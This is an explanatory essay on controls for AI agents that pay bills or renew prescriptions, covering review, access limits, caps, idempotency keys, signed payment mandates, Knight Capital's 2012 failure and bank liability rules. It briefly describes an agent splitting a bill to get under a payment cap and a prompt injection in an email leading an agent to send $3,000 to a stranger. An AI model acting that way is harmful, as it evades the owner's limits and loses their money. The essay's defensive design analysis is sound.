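A second reviewer helps most when they don't share the first reviewer's mistake. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors independently, only one error in 100 gets past both. If the second always agrees with the first, ten do. Citibank had three people review the Revlon payment, but all three held the same false belief about the software, so in effect they gave one opinion. It would have been better to tell one of them only that the bank was paying interest on the Revlon loan, and to ask how much money should leave the bank before showing them the order. The answer, about $8 million, would not have matched the amount in the order. Similarly, a nurse can estimate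 how many tablets a patient should get before scanning the barcode. The tumour experts who made their own estimates before seeing the AI's seldom gave them up, although that experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's estimate first.

A request to pay €48,200 to a familiar supplier looks fine on its own, but a bank statement showing €48,175 to the same supplier and a €25 fee suggests that the bill has already been paid. Similarly, a reviewer may question a request to renew lisinopril if the screen also shows that the last blood test was 11 months ago. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning too. This is riskier, because people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often accepted a wrong answer when the process seemed reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that AI explanations can increase trust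 in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to check. It is therefore safer to show the original documents than the agent's summary of them. The documents should come directly from the bank or laboratory, because an agent that has misread a statement will misreport it.

Reviewers also need to be allowed to take their time. A clerk whose manager counts approvals per hour will learn to approve requests without checking them carefully, and so will a nurse who expects a reprimand for delaying a dose.

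A firm can test whether its approvers review requests carefully. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests tracking how often they refuse, and warns that a rate near zero may mean they approve everything automatically. It may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, since even a perfect reviewer would refuse only 1% of the actions in the example above. To find out which, the firm can plant known errors among the requests and block any that are approved before they take effect. If a clerk approves 25 of 50 planted duplicate payments, the firm knows that its approval step catches about half of such errors.

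## Technical limits placed around the agent

A technical limit is a rule that software applies to every action an agent attempts, whether or not anybody is watching. The software applies it just as consistently after a month without errors, when a human approver's attention may have slipped, but it can check only what somebody thought to include in the rule. The limit also has to be separate from the agent, so a written instruction to the agent doesn't qualify, but a bank's block on payments over €10,000 from the agent's login does.

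### Access and separation of duties

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its job needs. An agent that reconciles accounts, for example, needs a login that can only read bank statements. The bank then rejects any payment order from that login, whether the order came from a wrong inference, a vague instruction or a malicious invoice. Read-only access is the strongest limit for any job that doesn't involve paying, because the firm doesn't have to predict how the agent will go wrong.

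An agent with read-only access to a firm's bank account can still cause payments indirectly. If it can edit the ledger, and the firm's software automatically pays any invoice listed as open, the agent can trigger a second payment by reopening a paid invoice. An agent with an email account can also ask a clerk to pay. The firm therefore needs to know what other programs and people do with the agent's output.

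Least privilege helps less when the job is to pay bills, because the agent needs a login that can make payments and may use it to pay the wrong bill. Separation of duties adds a second decision by barring whoever prepares a transaction from also releasing it. The agent prepares orders under one login, and a person or another program releases them under a different one. A second agent that uses the same model and reads the same ledger is a poor choice to release payments, because it may well make the same mistake. A person is more independent but may approve payments without checking them.

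An ordinary program can make part of the decision to release an order by comparing it with the approval on file. In Rupawalla's tests, such a program could have rejected every payment that broke the approval terms, though it could not have judged whether an approved payment was a good idea.

### Caps, payee lists and delays

A per-payment cap rejects any payment above a set amount, and a daily cap rejects any payment that would take the day's total above a set amount. A firm needs both, because an agent can get around a per-payment cap by splitting a bill. Wrong payments within both caps still go through, so caps mainly limit how much a firm can lose before somebody notices. With a daily cap of €50,000 and a weekly check of the account, unintended payments could reach €250,000 in five working days.

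The right level for a payment cap is hard to choose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for shopping and payment agents, notes that a loose policy allows large unauthorised payments and a tight one blocks legitimate work. A firm that regularly receives bills for €48,200 can't cap its bill-paying agent below that amount, so the cap will also let a duplicate of such a bill through. Caps work better when nearly all legitimate payments are small. Even a generous cap would have reduced the loss when the cryptocurrency agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a token.

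An approved payee list allows the agent to pay only accounts that a person has already verified. It protects well against invoices that carry a criminal's bank details, provided the list identifies payees by account number and the agent can't edit it. If the agent can change a supplier's details after reading an email about a new bank account, an attacker can get around the list by sending such an email. The list doesn't stop duplicate payments or wrong amounts, because that money goes to a genuine supplier.

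A delay before release leaves time to cancel an order at no cost, but it helps only if a person or a program checks the waiting orders. A program can look for duplicates by comparing each order with the others in the queue and with recent payments, but it must allow for small differences. In the constructed supplier case, the clerk's payment appears on the statement as €48,175, so a search for identical amounts would catch the agent's retry but miss its first order for €48,200.

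### Making a repeated request count once

An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated request count only once. The firm's payment software attaches a unique label to each order, and the bank stores the label with the result. If the bank's reply gets lost and the software sends the order again under the same label, the bank returns the stored result without paying again. The agent no longer has to work out whether its first attempt succeeded. Li proved that no agent can always work this out.

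Such keys prevent duplicate payments only if the bank supports them and the retry carries the same key. If the model writes a new key for each attempt, the bank treats the retry as a new order, so it is safer for the payment software to create the key. If the key consists only of the invoice number, the bank will ignore the second instalment of a bill paid in two parts. If it includes the time of the request, it won't match on a retry.

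Unique references prevented most but not all duplicates in Li's tests, so a firm sending thousands of payments would still want another check. A reference also can't link the agent's order to an earlier payment made another way, such as the clerk's payment through the bank's website.

### Signed payment mandates

For purchases, technology and card companies are developing mandates, which are digital documents that state what an agent may buy or pay. The user or the agent signs a mandate with a cryptographic key, and any later change to the document makes the signature invalid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. When the user is present, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase works as follows:

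1. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant returns a signed checkout.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates for that checkout.
3. The user reviews and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code and no language model.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks the purchase mandate against the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to that checkout.
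6. The merchant and the processor return receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute along with the mandates.

If the user won't be present for a purchase, they sign open mandates beforehand, which set limits on the purchase and name the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs the final mandates with that key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and credential provider then check the purchase against the user's limits. These can include a range of amounts, a total budget, a set of payees, a payment date and how often the agent may pay, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

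The protocol treats the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. If a payment fails, the agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection receipt for the previous one. A timeout produces no receipt, so the agent must not try again. This would prevent a blind retry, but the purchase stays stuck until somebody finds out what happened.

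A budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment because somebody has to keep a running total. If a mandate allows the agent to use cards from two banks, each bank may know only what was spent on its own card. EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical standards for chip cards, released a draft framework in September for a shared service that would track a user's instructions and how much of them an agent has already used. EMVCo was still collecting comments on the draft at the end of that month.

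Every program also has to read the numbers the same way. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget has no stated unit, so one program could read it as a hundred times larger than another does.

The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and planned to add it to its agent payment service, as its chief digital officer explained in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). Under the draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026), a user's approval of a final purchase expires after about 15 minutes, permission for an agent to shop alone after 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's signature on a purchase after about five minutes. These expiry times limit how long a thief could use a stolen mandate.

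The scheme enforces limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. One of its examples is an instruction to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. An agent following that instruction could buy a child's racket for an adult and still meet every enforced limit.

Visa issues tokens that stand in for the real card number and checks a registered agent's signature before it releases payment credentials. Users can preset dollar limits, permitted merchant types or prompts for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. A separate protocol helps merchants distinguish registered agents from malicious bots. However, an agent's identity doesn't show that it is buying the right thing.

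These standards are still changing. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent's specification was a draft of version 0.1 in April 2026. That month, Google announced AP2's support for purchases without the user present (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that works on replacing passwords, is using both schemes as the starting point for a common standard.

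*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for agents, describes the main weaknesses of mandates. Mandates are strong evidence of what somebody signed, but they don't show that the goods matched the user's request, and they work only where merchants have adopted them. An agent that knows a customer's password may still be able to buy through the ordinary website without a mandate.

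### Limits on prescriptions

A closed drug list, like the one in Doctronic's pilot, lets an assistant order only the drugs on it. The software can enforce the list exactly, but the list contains no information about the patient, so it doesn't block a listed drug that is dangerous for that patient.

An unchanged-dose rule compares the new order with the existing prescription and blocks the order if the dose differs. It would stop an assistant from doubling a dose because the patient said he had been taking two tablets. If a patient's dose is made up of two different tablets, the software has to compare the total daily dose. Otherwise the assistant could drop one tablet as an apparent duplicate and renew the other unchanged. The rule also depends on the clinic's record being accurate. Pharmacy dispensing histories can help, because they may predate a mistake in that record.

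Hard stops on dose and frequency reject any order outside a fixed range. The hospital that gave a boy 38½ antibiotic tablets had alerts instead, which staff could dismiss and continue. A hard stop at, say, four tablets would have sent the order back to the doctor. The software must check the final number of tablets, not just the figure the doctor typed. The range also has to fit the patient, because a normal dose for most adults may be too high for someone with failing kidneys.

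Some hard stops need exceptions. Doctors prescribe methotrexate daily for short periods to treat certain cancers, so a hospital can't block all daily orders. A renewal assistant can still block every daily order, because a cancer specialist should handle those patients.

A rule that requires recent laboratory results makes the assistant check that a result exists, is recent enough and is in a safe range. In the constructed lisinopril case, the woman's last blood test was 11 months old, so a 12-month limit would have allowed her renewal and a six-month limit would have stopped it. A better rule would also require a new test after any change to a drug that affects potassium, but the software can apply it only if it has a record of the change.

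Forced escalation sends a case to a clinician whenever required information is missing. It counters the tendency of language models to carry on without asking, but it works only if the software can tell that something is missing. The software can detect an empty potassium field, but it would miss the omission of spironolactone prescribed by a separate clinic, because a medicine list with one drug missing looks complete. It could instead check when somebody last compared the list with the pharmacy's records, and escalate if that was too long ago.

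The pharmacist's check comes after all these limits and is independent of the company that runs the assistant. A pharmacist can notice an unusual quantity even if nobody wrote a rule about it, but can often compare it only with the pharmacy's own records.

Ghafouri's tests give some support for fixed rules, because a rule checker working alongside AI judges caught nearly all the planted errors. However, the checker examined the orders afterwards. To protect patients, a clinic would need to run such a checker before orders reached the pharmacy and measure how many safe orders it blocked.

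### Knight Capital and the missing halt

Limits on single actions can miss a system that repeats a small mistake thousands of times. The brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on August 1, 2012, when its trading software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The software was conventional and involved no AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

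The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function originally counted completed trades and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function.

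When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling regardless of how much it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The constructed reconciliation agent made a similar mistake when it sent a payment again because it had no information that the first had gone through.

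The SEC's findings show which limits were missing or ineffective.

| Limit | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Second check on new code | No requirement for another technician to review the installation |
| Comparison of incoming and outgoing orders | None in the router |
| Price limit | A 9.5% limit that did not apply to these 212 orders |
| Cap on one account | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing that stopped trading automatically |
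| Cap for the whole firm | None that blocked orders automatically |
| Alarm | 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, which nobody acted on |
| Automatic halt | None for the router |
| Incident procedure | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

A cap linked to an automatic halt would have helped Knight most. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, so its positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. An enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately.

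Knight instead relied on people to monitor its positions. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to make the same error.

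When a payment agent exceeds its limits, the firm can prevent further payments by cutting off the agent's access before looking for the cause. Besides stopping the model, the firm needs to cancel the agent's login and hold any orders it has already prepared, because they could still be released. For a prescribing assistant, staff need a list of patients who have already received medicines it prescribed.

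Partnership on AI recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that automatic monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm staff or miss critical failures.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after one trading group mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A firm would make the same mistake if it responded to a duplicate payment by adding a check for only one supplier.

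### The constructed cases with one control at a time

In the supplier case, the clerk had already paid the bill. The agent then made a second payment of €48,200 and, after a lost reply, a third. The table shows what would have happened if the firm had added just one control and the agent had otherwise behaved the same way.

| Control | Second payment | Third payment | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|
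| Read-only bank access | Blocked | Blocked | €96,400 |
| Separation of duties | Depends on who releases it | Depends on who releases it | €0 to €96,400 |
| Cap of €10,000 per payment | Blocked | Blocked | €96,400 |
| Cap of €50,000 per payment | Goes through | Goes through | €0 |
| Cap of €50,000 per day | Goes through | Blocked if on the same day | €48,200 |
| Approved payee list | Goes through | Goes through | €0 |
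| One-day delay, with a check for identical orders | Goes through | Blocked | €48,200 |
| Idempotency key | Goes through | Blocked | €48,200 |
| Signed mandate required for each payment | Blocked | Blocked | €96,400 |

The €10,000 cap is less reliable than the table suggests. To clear the list, an agent could split the bill into five payments of €9,640, so the firm would also need a daily cap. The mandate works because nobody had authorised the agent to pay this bill. A standing mandate for any bill from this supplier up to €50,000 would have allowed the second payment.

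Read-only access is the simplest solution, because this agent had no reason to pay anyone. It would still report the invoice as unpaid, and the manager might then pay it. But the manager would have a chance to notice the €25 fee, and the agent could not send another €48,200 after the lost reply.

In the prescribing cases, the assistant renewed a weekly methotrexate prescription as a daily one. It also renewed lisinopril for a woman who was taking spironolactone and had not had a recent blood test.

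| Control | Methotrexate | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's drug list | Blocked, because the drug isn't listed | Allowed |
| Unchanged dose, compared with the clinic's record | Allowed, because the record is wrong | Allowed |
| Unchanged dose, compared with dispensing history | Blocked if the history shows the weekly dose | Allowed |
| Hard stop on frequency | Blocked | Allowed |
| Blood test within six months | Allowed if he has a recent normal result | Blocked |
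| Access to the heart clinic's record | Allowed | Escalated if the interaction checker finds the spironolactone |
| Pharmacist's check | Probably stopped | Stopped only if the pharmacist knows about the spironolactone or asks about tests |

The methotrexate order is wrong for almost any patient who would use a renewal service, so a fixed rule can block it. The lisinopril order is ordinary, and only information about this woman shows that it is unsafe. A company could add hundreds of dose limits and still not stop it. To do so, the company needs the missing record or a rule that blocks the order when the blood test is old, even if nothing else looks wrong.

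### What the limits cost

Read-only access and idempotency keys cost little once they are in place, although someone else has to pay the genuine bills that a read-only agent finds. Delaying payments costs more, because many suppliers offer a discount for paying early. If a one-day hold makes the firm miss a 2% discount on a €48,200 bill, it loses €964. The firm can avoid most of these losses by starting its payment run a day earlier, or by holding only payments that are unusually large or go to a new account.

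Strict limits on what an agent can prescribe return work to clinicians and can leave patients without medicine. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew lisinopril, 300 have had no potassium test in the past six months, and ten of those 300 have a dangerous potassium level. Requiring a test before renewal would identify all ten but also delay 290 people whose renewals would have been safe. Some of those 290 may stop treatment because getting to a laboratory is difficult.

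A limit doesn't always have to end in a refusal. If a patient's blood test is overdue, a clinician might authorise a week's supply while arranging the test. A short supply matters even more for drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as epilepsy medicines. But an order for daily methotrexate should not go out even for a week, because a few days of the wrong dose can cause serious harm. The company has to decide for each drug what happens after a block, and make sure somebody is available to deal with the case.

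People also tend to loosen limits over time if they block too much legitimate work. A manager with forty blocked bills may raise the cap and forget to lower it, or give the agent a colleague's login. A temporary increase is safer if it expires automatically and the agent can't request it on its own. Each month, the firm can also review which legitimate payments the cap blocked and raise the cap for only those suppliers.

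## Who authorised the action and who bears the loss

Approval steps, record checks and software limits cost money, and whoever bears the loss from a mistake has the strongest reason to pay for them. Several large American banks have recently rewritten their terms so that customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. A patient injured by an AI prescription might hold the developer, a doctor or a pharmacist responsible, and the law is largely unclear about which of them is liable.

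### How liability affects prevention

Suppose a bank's customers make a million payments a month through agents, and one in 10,000 is an accidental duplicate of $200, for a total loss of $20,000 a month. A check that costs the bank $5,000 a month and stops half of the duplicates would prevent $10,000 in losses. The bank will want the check if it has to refund its customers. If it doesn't, 100 customers lose $200 each, and the bank gains nothing by paying for a check that the customers can't install themselves.

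The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. With AI agents, who that is depends on the mistake. A bank is well placed to notice a duplicate payment, but it can't see when an agent makes a payment for a customer who asked only for a balance. The agent's developer can prevent that mistake more easily by making the agent ask before it pays. Customers choose which agent to trust and how much money it can access. If banks refunded every loss, customers would have less reason to choose carefully, and banks would have more reason to block agents altogether.

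### Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. Under the rule's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The rule covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

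Regulation E does not protect a firm whose agent pays a supplier twice. American commercial law generally treats a business payment order as the customer's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure in good faith, so the firm often bears the loss when the login was valid.

Regulation E has an exception for a person who, in the wording of an older version reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. PART 205—ELECTRONIC FUND TRANSFERS (REGULATION E)*, "was furnished the access device" by the consumer. An access device is a card, code, password or other means of getting into the account. If a man lends his sister a debit card to withdraw $50 and she withdraws $500, he normally can't claim the difference from the bank. The exception ends once he tells the bank, not just his sister, that she may no longer make transfers.

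A consumer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report it, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

| When the consumer reports the problem | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has stolen the card or password | $50 |
| After two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before the report |

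The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that their card has been stolen but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer bears $500 of the loss ($50 of the first sum and $450 of the second). If the two amounts are reversed, the consumer bears $150. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card.

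### What the banks changed

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24, 2026. The bank's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Section 15 of the agreement uses firmer wording, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). The section also covers business banking.

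Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo accepts no duty to check an agent's authority and does not monitor agents' transactions. The customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its mandate.

The bank already had a similar rule for people. Under the previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), from May, the bank treated a customer as having authorised all of a delegate's actions, "including those you did not want or intend". But a delegate gets a separate username, and the customer can restrict some users to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's access.

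Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did, and show it on request. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

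Other banks have taken similar positions.

| Bank | Terms or message to customers |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Since October 27, nobody else may log in with a customer's credentials. A customer who lets an outside AI in bears all losses, including from acts nobody intended. |
| Citi | Everything an outside agent does counts as the customer's act, even if someone hacks the agent. |
| PNC | Changed its terms in the same week as Citi. |
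| Citizens | Emailed customers a message similar to the other banks' terms. |

Citi's terms are the harshest on customers whose AI agents are hacked, as 송 (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. The terms don't apply to Citi's own AI agents, according to Colliander, so a customer could be treated differently for the same mistake depending on whose agent made it.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America has restricted agents while it works out who should be liable for payments they authorise. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Human approval would prevent some losses, whereas a liability clause only determines who pays for them.

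### The banks' argument

The argument for making customers pay has four steps:

1. The customer gave the agent the login.
2. When a customer gives someone a login, that person's transfers are authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise.
3. An AI agent counts as such a person.
4. The customer therefore authorised the agent's transfers and must bear the loss.

Mondaq's legal alert *Authorizing agentic payments* supports this reading. It explains that a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer supplied credentials so that an agent could make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. This is also reasonably fair to the bank, which didn't choose the agent and never saw its instructions.

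The objection that an AI agent isn't a person helps customers less than it seems to, because under Regulation E a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is merely a tool, the customer arguably made the payment, just as they would with a budgeting program. State laws on electronic commerce often attribute a program's actions to whoever uses it. The customer could argue instead that the company running the agent, which is a legal person, made the transfer. But if the customer gave that company the login, the exception applies again.

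A better objection is that permission to do one thing isn't permission to do everything. This objection probably fails for a customer who let an agent pay bills and found that it had paid one twice, because it would also fail for the man who lent his sister a card. It is stronger for a customer who gave the agent a password only to look up balances. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* describes the exception as covering someone who received both the access device and actual authority to make transfers, and this customer never gave the agent that authority. The bank can reply that the regulation's exception mentions only the access device.

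Even then, the customer may not recover the money. In the earlier hypothetical, an agent paid a builder $900 when the customer had asked only how much they owed. If the customer did owe $900, they benefited from the payment because it settled their debt, so the transfer may not meet the definition of unauthorised.

Banks can't avoid these questions by writing stricter contracts. Under the CFPB's comments on liability, an agreement can lower a consumer's share of an unauthorised transfer but can't raise it above what Regulation E allows. If the rule already treats an agent's payment as authorised, stricter terms change little for consumers. If it doesn't, a contract that calls the payment authorised shouldn't remove the protection. Colliander reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both limit their terms to what the law permits. Still, a customer who has read that they use an agent "AT YOUR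 OWN RISK" may never ask for a refund.

### Hacked agents and withdrawn permission

Citi's clause on hacking looks the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. If a thief steals a password from an agent's developer and logs in, the thief is a person other than the customer and has no authority, because the customer gave the password to the agent, not to the thief. Even if the customer was careless to trust the agent, carelessness doesn't increase a consumer's liability.

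Prompt injection makes it harder to decide who authorised a payment. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes the agent to send $3,000 to a stranger. The agent has the login with the customer's consent and makes the transfer itself. A bank would compare the agent to the sister who took too much money, while the customer would compare the transfer to theft. The customer's argument is fairer, since the stranger decided where the money went, but a court could reasonably focus on who held the login.

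Wells Fargo's demand for proof also fits poorly with Regulation E. The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the other person's transfers are no longer authorised. Customers can notify the bank by phone, in person or in writing. For the liability limits, notice counts once they have taken reasonable steps to give it, whether or not a particular employee receives it. The statute behind the rule requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Requiring customers who have already notified the bank to prove that they withdrew the agent's access seems to reverse that burden.

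The table applies the rule to four constructed cases involving a consumer account.

| What happens | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A customer lets an agent pay bills, and it pays one twice. | The transfer is authorised. The customer has to recover the money from the payee. |
| A customer lets an agent only read balances, and it sends $900 to someone they don't owe. | Unclear |
| A customer tells the bank that an agent no longer has permission, and the agent sends $900 the next day. | The bank bears the loss. |
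| A thief steals the login from the agent's developer and sends $900. The customer reports it the day they learn of the theft. | The customer bears at most $50. |

Credit cards have a separate rule. As Mondaq explains, a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute some payments, such as those for goods that never arrived. A shopping agent is therefore safer with a credit card than with a bank password, though the ability to dispute payments doesn't help a customer whose agent places a valid order for something they didn't want.

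### Regulators and courts

According to Colliander, neither courts nor regulators have decided whether an AI agent falls under the exception for someone who has the customer's login. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Public rulings may still be slow to come, because Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and requires customers to give up class actions, and few people will hire a lawyer over a single $900 payment.

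*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, December 8, 2026). A state might find a contract term unfair or misleading without first deciding whether software is a legal person.

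Albu reports that the banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Terms that frighten customers away from using agents therefore help the banks keep those deposits, as well as limiting their losses.

### The European approach

Under European Union law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right credentials. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 under the similar British rules. But a customer who was grossly negligent with their credentials can bear the whole loss, and giving a password to an unapproved agent might count as gross negligence. American consumers don't face that risk, because negligence doesn't affect their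 liability under Regulation E.

Europe also requires companies that start payments on a customer's behalf to get authorisation from a regulator. If one of them causes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company responsible. An AI developer with this authorisation would therefore have a financial reason to prevent its agent from making such payments. The system works less well for an agent that logs in with a customer's password, because its developer may not have this authorisation.

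### Guaranteed compensation

The proposed Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) would arrange compensation before an agent starts work. For ordinary services, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until the agent has delivered. When an agent must handle the customer's own money, an underwriter assesses the risk, charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer for specified failures. The underwriter can also require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

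Suppose an agent sends a wrong payment of $500 once in 2,000 payments. The average loss is 25 cents per payment, so a premium of 40 cents would leave the underwriter 15 cents for costs and profit. If an idempotency key halved the error rate, the average loss would fall to 12.5 cents and the underwriter could charge less. Unlike a bank clause that leaves the loss with the customer, a lower premium would reward a developer for adding the safeguard.

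However, agents' errors are difficult to insure because they tend to cluster. An underwriter covering 100,000 of these payments would expect 50 claims, worth $25,000. But one faulty update to the agent could cause thousands of wrong payments in a day, and every affected customer would claim at once. The parties would also need to agree on what counts as a failure. A duplicate payment is easy to prove, but a customer who regrets a purchase can say that the agent misunderstood. A signed mandate would help settle such disputes.

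### Who counts as the prescriber

Medicine has no equivalent of the $50 limit. An injured patient usually has to show that somebody was careless or a product was defective, and that this caused the injury. Both can be hard to prove when the mistake was a missing blood test.

Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner. An AI system has no licence, and renewals in Doctronic's Utah pilot carry a doctor's name. As long as a doctor approves every renewal in advance, that doctor is the prescriber in the ordinary sense. In the later phases, if a doctor sees a renewal too late or not at all, the software would have made the decision and the doctor would be the prescriber only in name.

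Utah waived only its licensing rules, so a doctor could keep their licence after a harmful renewal but still be sued for damages. A duty of care generally depends on a relationship between doctor and patient, so a doctor who never saw the request could deny owing any duty. The patient could reply that the pharmacy dispensed the drug because of the doctor's name.

Doctronic has said that it holds malpractice insurance covering its AI system. Without insurance, a young company may not have enough money to compensate a badly injured patient. An insurer also has a reason to ask for safeguards, and may push harder for them than a state that wants its pilot to succeed. But insurance pays only for claims the policy covers, up to its limit.

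### The FDA and a bill in Congress

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. An assistant that prepares prescription renewals for a doctor might meet that condition. One that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy has no clinician to review its reasons, so removing the doctor strengthens the case for FDA regulation. The agency has nonetheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilot.

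This restraint spares the developer a costly review but leaves it more exposed to lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks many injury claims under state law. A developer gets no such protection when the FDA simply chooses not to require review. The agency could also change its mind, because it has only signalled restraint and has not approved the product.

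The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would allow an AI system to count as a prescriber under federal drug law. The state would have to authorise the system, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or otherwise authorise it. The bill would remove the need for a doctor's name on the order and require the federal review that Utah's pilot has not had so far. It would not settle who pays for a harmful prescription. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

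### Developer, doctor, pharmacist and state

| | Strongest reason to hold them responsible | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It designed the questions, the checks and the rules for escalation. | The patient gave wrong answers, or a doctor approved the renewal. |
| Doctor | They approved the renewal or allowed the use of their name. | They never saw the request, or the assistant left out a crucial fact. |
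| Pharmacist | They dispensed an order that was plainly dangerous. | The order looked normal, and they had no access to the clinic's record. |
| State | It allowed the pilot and set its conditions. | Governments are often immune from claims over licensing decisions. |

In the hypothetical methotrexate case, the order is for six tablets every day instead of once a week. The pharmacist would have a weak defence, because the dose is obviously dangerous and courts commonly expect pharmacists to question such an order. The developer would also risk liability, because a limit on frequency would have stopped the order. The clinic whose clerk entered the wrong frequency might share the blame.

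In the lisinopril case, the dose was normal, so the pharmacist would have a good defence unless the pharmacy's records showed the spironolactone. A doctor who approved the renewal in advance would have to explain why they accepted an 11-month-old blood test for a 71-year-old with weak kidneys. If no doctor reviewed it, the patient's best claim would be against the developer, which could have required a recent test. The developer would point out that the patient said she had started no new medicines, but that is a weak excuse, because patients often forget to mention medicines and the assistant's designers should expect it.

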